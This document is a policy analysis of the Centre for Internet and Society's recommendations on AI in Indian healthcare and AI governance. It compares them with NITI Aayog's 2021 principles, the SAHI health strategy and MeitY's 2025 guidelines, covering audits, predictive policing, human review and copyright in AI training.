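CIS describes the medical algorithmic audit, a method that covers much more than security and that Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022. To audit a tool that reads chest X-rays, for example, the auditors would first define its purpose and the setting in which doctors would use it. They would list the ways it could fail and rank them by risk, then collect the data and, if possible, the model. Next they would study its errors, test it separately on different groups of patients and try to make it fail. Afterwards the developer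 might retrain the model, or the hospital might have a radiologist check certain results, and the auditors would plan a repeat audit.

### Internal and external auditors

Internal auditors can see the model and talk to the people who built it. They are also closer to management, so the company is more likely to act on what they find. But the company chooses the auditors and decides what they examine, and staff may fear retaliation if they report something serious.

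An outside auditor is freer to ask awkward questions, such as whether a system works equally well for poor patients. But the company may withhold the data needed to answer them, or ignore the findings if no law requires it to act. Either kind of audit can become "audit-washing", in which a company uses a superficial check to make a questionable product look safe.

CIS recommends common standards, which the government, the medical profession or an independent board could develop, and wants companies to publish the results of internal audits. It also asks developers to disclose some information about their models and training data so that outsiders can test them, but does not specify which information. It recognises that a full audit might be too expensive for a small hospital, and suggests that several parties could each examine one part of a system and share the cost.

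Hospitals already have some leverage because they can refuse to buy unaudited systems. CIS proposes something similar when it recommends contracts that require regular feedback and assessments at set points. Its general case for auditing is weaker. The researchers admit that audit practices varied too much for them to judge whether audits work, and their claims about the benefits rely mainly on earlier literature.

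### The recommendations and the government's 2026 health strategy

In the study, CIS also recommends a common policy on sharing health data, with patients' groups and doctors involved in writing it. It wants hospitals to have separate staff for data entry, after one district hospital had to use its existing staff to create digital health IDs. It says public money should pay for maintenance as well as development and should benefit public hospitals, and that the government should disclose the finances of its partnerships with companies. CIS drew on the survey in its 2025 comments on AI governance.

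The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026), known as SAHI, addresses many of the same issues in 32 recommendations. The health minister launched it on 17 February 2026, according to Ashoka University's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026).

| Problem | CIS, 2024 | SAHI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data that leaves people out | Better Indian data that different institutions can use | Data from many care settings, beyond a few well-resourced facilities |
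| Errors in records | Separate data-entry staff; hospitals assess their own capacity first | National minimum standards for data quality |
| Little contact between doctors and developers | Doctors help to develop models and give continuous feedback | Companies develop tools with health systems and fit them into existing work |
| Inconsistent audits | Common standards and published results | Checks in proportion to risk; training for auditors and regulators |
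| Dependence on vendors | Contracts with regular feedback and assessments | Public purchasing based on needs, outcomes, safety and compatibility |

SAHI gives more detail than CIS on what should happen after a hospital installs a system. It recommends monitoring for "drift", a decline in performance as patients or data change. It also proposes dividing liability among developers, providers and users case by case, which responds to a concern that doctors and developers had raised with CIS. Its recommendations on audits are less demanding than CIS's. It says developers should disclose how they evaluated a system, but not that they should publish audit findings, which is CIS's main protection against audit-washing.

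The ministry calls SAHI a guiding framework and sets no deadlines or penalties. Hospitals and developers can therefore ignore it unless a regulator or public purchaser turns its recommendations into requirements.

The similarities do not show that CIS influenced the ministry. The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 ethical guidelines had already covered data quality and discrimination and suggested internal and external audits. CIS discusses these guidelines at length, and the ministry counts them among the existing rules for health AI. The ministry says it consulted civil society organisations, but the committee that wrote SAHI had no member from one or from a patients' group. It did include a Google executive and the president of a health industry association.

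AI already reaches far more patients than CIS's interviews suggest. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare reports that AI has suggested possible diagnoses to doctors in more than 282 million consultations since April 2023 on eSanjeevani, the government's telemedicine service. The ministry says these suggestions improved the quality of consultations, but gives no error rate.

Alongside SAHI, the government launched BODH, a platform for developers to test health AI before wide use. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur built BODH with the National Health Authority. BODH could provide the independent check that CIS found missing, but the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), a government briefing, does not say whether developers must use it or whether the public will see the results.

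The same briefing presents Scaida BrainCT, a tool that helps radiologists read brain scans, as an example of what SAHI is meant to achieve. More than 30 facilities outside the big cities have used it on over 15,000 scans, and a radiologist signs every report. The Press Information Bureau says the tool has sped up this work, but does not say how often it misses an injury.

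## Comments on the AI principles of 2020 and the draft guidelines of 2025

CIS also commented on two government drafts that covered AI in every sector. In August 2020 it urged NITI Aayog to base its AI principles on constitutional rights, which courts can enforce, rather than ethics alone. In March 2025 it asked a MeitY subcommittee for more checks on AI systems before deployment. NITI Aayog's final papers contain wording close to CIS's. MeitY's final guidelines rely on existing law and voluntary measures and put innovation ahead of caution.

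### Constitutional rights and "ethical AI"

NITI Aayog's Responsible AI draft, the *Working Document* (2020), was a set of slides for an expert consultation on 21 July 2020. It proposed seven principles: safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and protection of positive human values. NITI Aayog drew these from cases of harm around the world, international standards and the Indian Constitution. It also cited the Supreme Court's doctrine of "constitutional morality", under which the values of the Constitution outrank prevailing social attitudes.

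In *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon (2020) called the draft "a significant statement of intent". They praised it as the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights, and said earlier ones had paid lip service to vaguer ideas such as "ethical AI". The difference matters in practice because a person can go to court when the state violates a fundamental right but not when a company ignores its own ethical principles.

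CIS had argued against relying on ethics about a year earlier. In *What is the problem with 'Ethical AI'?*, Basu and Pranav MB counted at least 32 public and private initiatives on ethical AI, most of them with loose wording such as "seek to avoid". Following Brett Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, they compared AI with medicine, where ethical codes work better. Doctors owe a duty to their patients, but a developer's main duty is to an employer. Doctors can also look at how colleagues handled similar cases, while developers have few precedents and no agreed way of applying their principles. Most importantly, the law can punish doctors who behave badly.

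Without such a law, Basu and Pranav MB argued, companies can publish principles and pay for ethics research to avoid regulation. They disclosed that CIS itself received money from Google and Facebook for AI research. They still saw a role for ethics on questions the law does not settle. About 3,000 Google employees, for example, signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to study battlefield images for the US Department of Defense. No law prohibited the project, so the employees had to argue on ethical grounds.

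The main difficulty with this position is that fundamental rights chiefly bind the state, so someone whose bank or employer uses a biased system usually needs an ordinary statute. Basu and Pranav MB thought India already had enough law and did not need a new "Law of Artificial Intelligence". They cited Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who argued in 1996 that a separate law of cyberspace made no more sense than a "law of the horse". By August 2020, however, Basu and his new co-authors were telling NITI Aayog that India needed a specific framework for AI accountability, and they gave the lack of any AI law as a reason to worry about the AI garage.

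CIS applied its criticism of ethics to two of NITI Aayog's proposals. NITI Aayog wanted universities to teach AI ethics. Mohandas and colleagues called this "a limited lens" and wanted students to also learn about the Constitution, international human rights norms and empirical research methods. NITI Aayog also proposed ethics committees, and CIS asked how these would fit in with existing regulators and which level of government they would belong to.

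### Predictive policing

In the draft, NITI Aayog asked whether the "users" of an AI system could understand why it made a decision. CIS replied that the user and the person affected are often different people, and gave predictive policing as an example. CIS had studied predictive policing in "Use of Algorithmic Techniques for Law Enforcement", an article published that year in *Economic and Political Weekly*.

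Mohandas and colleagues considered explainability "an insufficient standard" for the state's use of AI, because the user who receives an explanation may not be the person affected. For example, if software predicts burglaries on a certain street, a police officer may stop a man who lives there. The software may explain clearly to the officer, who is its user, that it chose the street because of past arrests. But the man does not see this explanation and cannot dispute it, and the officer has little reason to dispute it for him. In contrast, a farmer who receives an alert about his crops is both the user and the person who benefits.

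CIS wanted a person or an official body to make the final decision, with the AI only assisting. In policing this may not achieve much, since the person who decides could be the same officer who is using the AI. People also tend to trust a computer's advice too readily, known as automation bias, which NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021) discusses. Human review protects ordinary people only if the reviewer is independent, as a magistrate would be, and CIS did not ask for an independent reviewer.

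NITI Aayog's paper includes a better-designed example, India's public health insurance scheme, which uses AI to flag suspicious claims. The patient still gets treatment without delay, and a state anti-fraud unit investigates before the scheme pays the hospital, so a mistake by the software delays only the payment. A police stop has no such safeguard, because the harm happens at once.

CIS's proposals for contracts were more practical. Mohandas and colleagues read the Constitution as making the state answerable for violations of fundamental rights even when a private partner carries out a public function. They wanted each contract to specify who is liable and how often auditors examine the system, and to state that the developer might have to publish the source code if someone challenges the algorithm in court. They argued that this would also benefit companies, which would know the risks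 before starting a project. As in 2018, CIS asked for the code but not the trained model.

The submission is less reliable on foreign law. Mohandas and colleagues describe the Algorithmic Accountability Act as a proposal in New York City, but their link leads to a bill in the US Congress. NITI Aayog had already listed the bill correctly in the draft. They liked the bill because it placed duties on organisations rather than on "the AI system". However, it would have covered only certain commercial entities, so it was not a model for holding a police force to account.

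Finally, CIS wanted the government to consider a moratorium on uses of AI, including in policing and the courts, where the potential for harm is high and nobody can yet predict the effects. It would last until the effects "can be fully determined". Taken literally, this could mean a permanent ban, since nobody can learn all the effects of a system without using it. CIS did not say what evidence would be enough to lift the moratorium. Such evidence could come, for instance, from a year-long trial in which the police run the software without acting on its predictions and publish its error rates for different communities.

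### What NITI Aayog changed in 2021

NITI Aayog published its final principles in February 2021. In August, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) set out how government, companies and researchers should put them into practice.

| Issue | Draft, July 2020 | CIS, August 2020 | Final papers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the principles | Using AI "beneficially" | AI should enable fundamental rights | AI should enable fundamental rights |
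| Who needs an explanation | Users | People affected, as well as users | "Relevant stakeholders", including people affected |
| Definition of AI | Limited to "narrow" AI | Define it, perhaps as a dynamic learning system | The National Strategy's broad definition, limited to narrow AI |
| Human involvement | Mechanisms for handling errors | A human makes the final decision where power is unequal | Where potential harm is high, people can contest decisions and humans can step in |
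| Contracts | Provision for public audits | Terms on liability, audits and source code | Terms on liability and vendors' duties; access for auditors |
| High potential harm, unknown effects | No moratorium | Consider a moratorium | Sandboxes and controlled deployments |

The closest match is on fundamental rights. Mohandas and colleagues had written that AI must be "designed in a manner to enable fundamental rights", and NITI Aayog's final version has almost the same phrase. This suggests, but does not prove, that someone at NITI Aayog read the submission. NITI Aayog consulted ministries, experts and the public over 15 months, and its acknowledgements list Google, Microsoft and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy but not CIS.

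Other groups made overlapping points. SFLC.in complained that the draft offered no remedies for people harmed by AI and no plan for legislation. Like CIS, it also wanted more on accessibility. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group, commented on a later draft about enforcement. The main demands in IFF's *Ensuring that AI technology genuinely benefits the users* include strong regulation of private companies and risk-based restrictions on certain uses.

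CIS's only documented influence on NITI Aayog came from its earlier research rather than its comments. Satish and Syal cite the healthcare study from CIS's early compendium when they list matters that the government should clarify, such as informed consent and liability. NITI Aayog had already cited the study in the enforcement draft, also titled *Working Document*.

NITI Aayog moved closer to CIS's position on ethics committees in its enforcement draft, then away from it in the final paper. In the draft, it answered some of CIS's questions by describing a committee that would review AI systems bought by public bodies and recommend whether to approve each one. The members would include a lawyer, a social scientist and someone from the community concerned. In the final paper, Satish and Syal suggest only that complex projects might have an expert committee, and they warn against turning procurement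 into "a mechanism to issue clearances".

They also prefer testing to a moratorium. In a sandbox, a developer tests a product under a regulator's supervision, often with lighter rules. This can work for a lending app whose customers volunteer, but people in a neighbourhood where the police test software have no such choice. Satish and Syal discuss predictive policing as a gap in the law of evidence, because its output may not count as "electronic evidence". Closing that gap would matter at a trial, but it would not help someone whom the police stop and never charge.

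NITI Aayog was right to reject one of CIS's suggestions. The draft separated the direct effects of a particular system from indirect effects on society, such as job losses. CIS wanted to replace this with a distinction between intended and unintended discrimination. But automation can put people out of work without discriminating against anyone, so CIS's version would have left out much of what NITI Aayog wanted to cover.

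*Critical Analysis of “Responsible AI #AIforAll”*, an academic study of the approach document, criticises it more harshly than CIS criticised the draft. It lists factual inaccuracies and a lack of Indian context among the document's faults.

### The 2025 subcommittee report

The 2025 subcommittee report appeared on 6 January. The subcommittee wanted ministries and regulators to coordinate their work on AI, with a technical secretariat to advise them and run a database of AI incidents. It also proposed voluntary commitments by industry and "techno-legal" measures, which use technology to make sure people follow the rules. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, the consultation closed on 27 February. CIS posted its comments a week later, though it may have submitted them earlier.

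The subcommittee had chosen not to define AI. Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025), in *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations*, asked it to at least set out the scope of the term, because different systems have different functions. They did not propose a scope. CIS had used a narrow definition in 2020 and a much broader one in its 2024 health survey, which shows why the subcommittee may have wanted to avoid defining the term.

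CIS objected mainly to the order of the government's plans. Mohandas and colleagues wanted it to map the central and state laws that already apply to AI, and check whether regulators could enforce them, before it turned to techno-legal measures. They cited research on a programme in Andhra Pradesh that put land records on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The programme had some success, but it weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. This is a useful warning, since a person without internet access may be unable to correct a digital record. Their other example, that ChatGPT had done badly on questions from India's civil service exam, is poor evidence, because chatbots improve quickly and a techno-legal measure such as labelling AI-generated images does not depend on how well a chatbot answers exam questions.

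CIS pointed out that an incident database records harm only after it has happened. It wanted the government to also assess risks before deployment, starting with those that researchers and civil society had already identified. The subcommittee had emphasised reports from public bodies, but Mohandas and colleagues noted that these bodies often use systems built by others and may not recognise a fault. They wanted researchers and civil society groups to have access to the database. They also asked whose risks it would cover, since a company that loses clients because of AI and a patient wrongly refused insurance have very different problems.

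The subcommittee suggested bringing industry experts into the secretariat. CIS accepted the need for expertise but feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Mohandas and colleagues proposed a cap on industry's share of the members, full disclosure of affiliations, and places for civil society. They gave no figure for the cap. Disclosure would be easier to introduce than a cap and would also reveal the interests of non-profits that take money from technology companies.

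The Centre welcomed the subcommittee's decision to extend transparency to government, including law enforcement, but wanted audits in addition to voluntary disclosure. It cited its health survey in support, but wrongly presented the share of respondents who prioritised privacy and security in their checks as the share who had carried out such audits. The case for audits does not depend on this figure, because a company that chooses what to disclose can leave out failures that an auditor might find.

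### Copyright and AI training

In considering AI training, the subcommittee read the Copyright Act's exception for research as extremely narrow, excluding commercial research and even research by non-profit institutions. Mohandas and colleagues replied that it was "premature and unfounded" to presume that training on copyrighted work infringes copyright.

They argued that training is a "non-expressive" use, because a developer who trains a model on a novel wants it to learn patterns in the language and is not offering the novel to readers. They also described India's fair dealing exception as more open-ended than the other exceptions in the Act.

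The fair dealing argument is hard to apply to a company, because the exception covers "private or personal use, including research". The argument about non-expressive use is stronger, but the developer still has to copy the novel, and the Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy and store it. A court would have to decide whether the purpose of the copy matters. CIS was therefore right that the law is unsettled, but "unfounded" is too strong. Mohandas and colleagues also suggested that India create suitable exceptions if it wants to develop its own models, perhaps with different rules for different types of work and for uses in the public interest.

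A government working paper of December 2025 proposed another solution, in which developers would receive compulsory licences to train on copyrighted works and pay royalties to the owners. This resembles the compensatory liability regime that CIS had preferred to patents in 2018. If the royalty is high, small Indian developers may be unable to afford training, the same harm CIS had feared from patents.

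### MeitY's final guidelines

MeitY set up a new committee in July 2025, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and released the final guidelines on 5 November. The news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes them as significantly different from the January draft.

Several of CIS's concerns appear in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY recommends reviewing current laws for gaps and then making targeted amendments. CIS cannot take credit for the review, because the subcommittee had already included an analysis of legal gaps in January. MeitY also asks companies to give people a way to complain, and CIS had asked for means of redress. It says copyright law may need to change to allow large-scale training while protecting copyright holders.

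On other points MeitY went only part of the way or chose a different course:

- It recommends a risk assessment framework for India, but wants to base it on "real-world evidence of harm". CIS had asked for assessments before any harm occurs.
- It keeps techno-legal measures and plans to use them alongside the legal review, not after it.
- It asks companies to publish transparency reports. Audits are not among the measures for industry in the executive summary.
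- It proposes an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, with advice from an expert committee and technical support from the AI Safety Institute. CIS's worry about industry's share of the secretariat now applies to the expert committee.

MeitY also replaced NITI Aayog's constitutional principles with seven "sutras", adapted from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank of India committee. Under one sutra, humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible", which is close to what CIS wanted in 2020. Another, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. In 2020 CIS had asked for restraint to take priority where potential harm is high and the effects are unknown.

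### Existing law and voluntary measures

MeitY does not propose an AI law because, it argues, laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the risks, and its current assessment of those risks does not justify a separate law. Its main goal for now is to use AI for growth and development, and it fears that burdensome rules would hold back a young industry. It also argues that voluntary measures can start sooner and that regulators could later make some of them compulsory. S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, also emphasised existing laws at the launch, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India’s AI Governance Guidelines*.

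Basu and Pranav MB had used part of this argument when they opposed a new law of AI. But they wanted binding law to come first, with ethics filling the gaps, and they distrusted self-regulation. MeitY accepts that its approach depends on "timely and consistent enforcement". It also acknowledges that India has limited regulatory capacity, the weakness CIS had asked the subcommittee to examine.

The Press Information Bureau (2025) stated in December that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The guidelines are voluntary, so any restriction has to come from a regulator with legal powers. The sectoral regulators that MeitY names in its summary cover banking, securities, telecommunications and competition. None of them supervises the police, so a person stopped because of a prediction would still have to rely on the courts.
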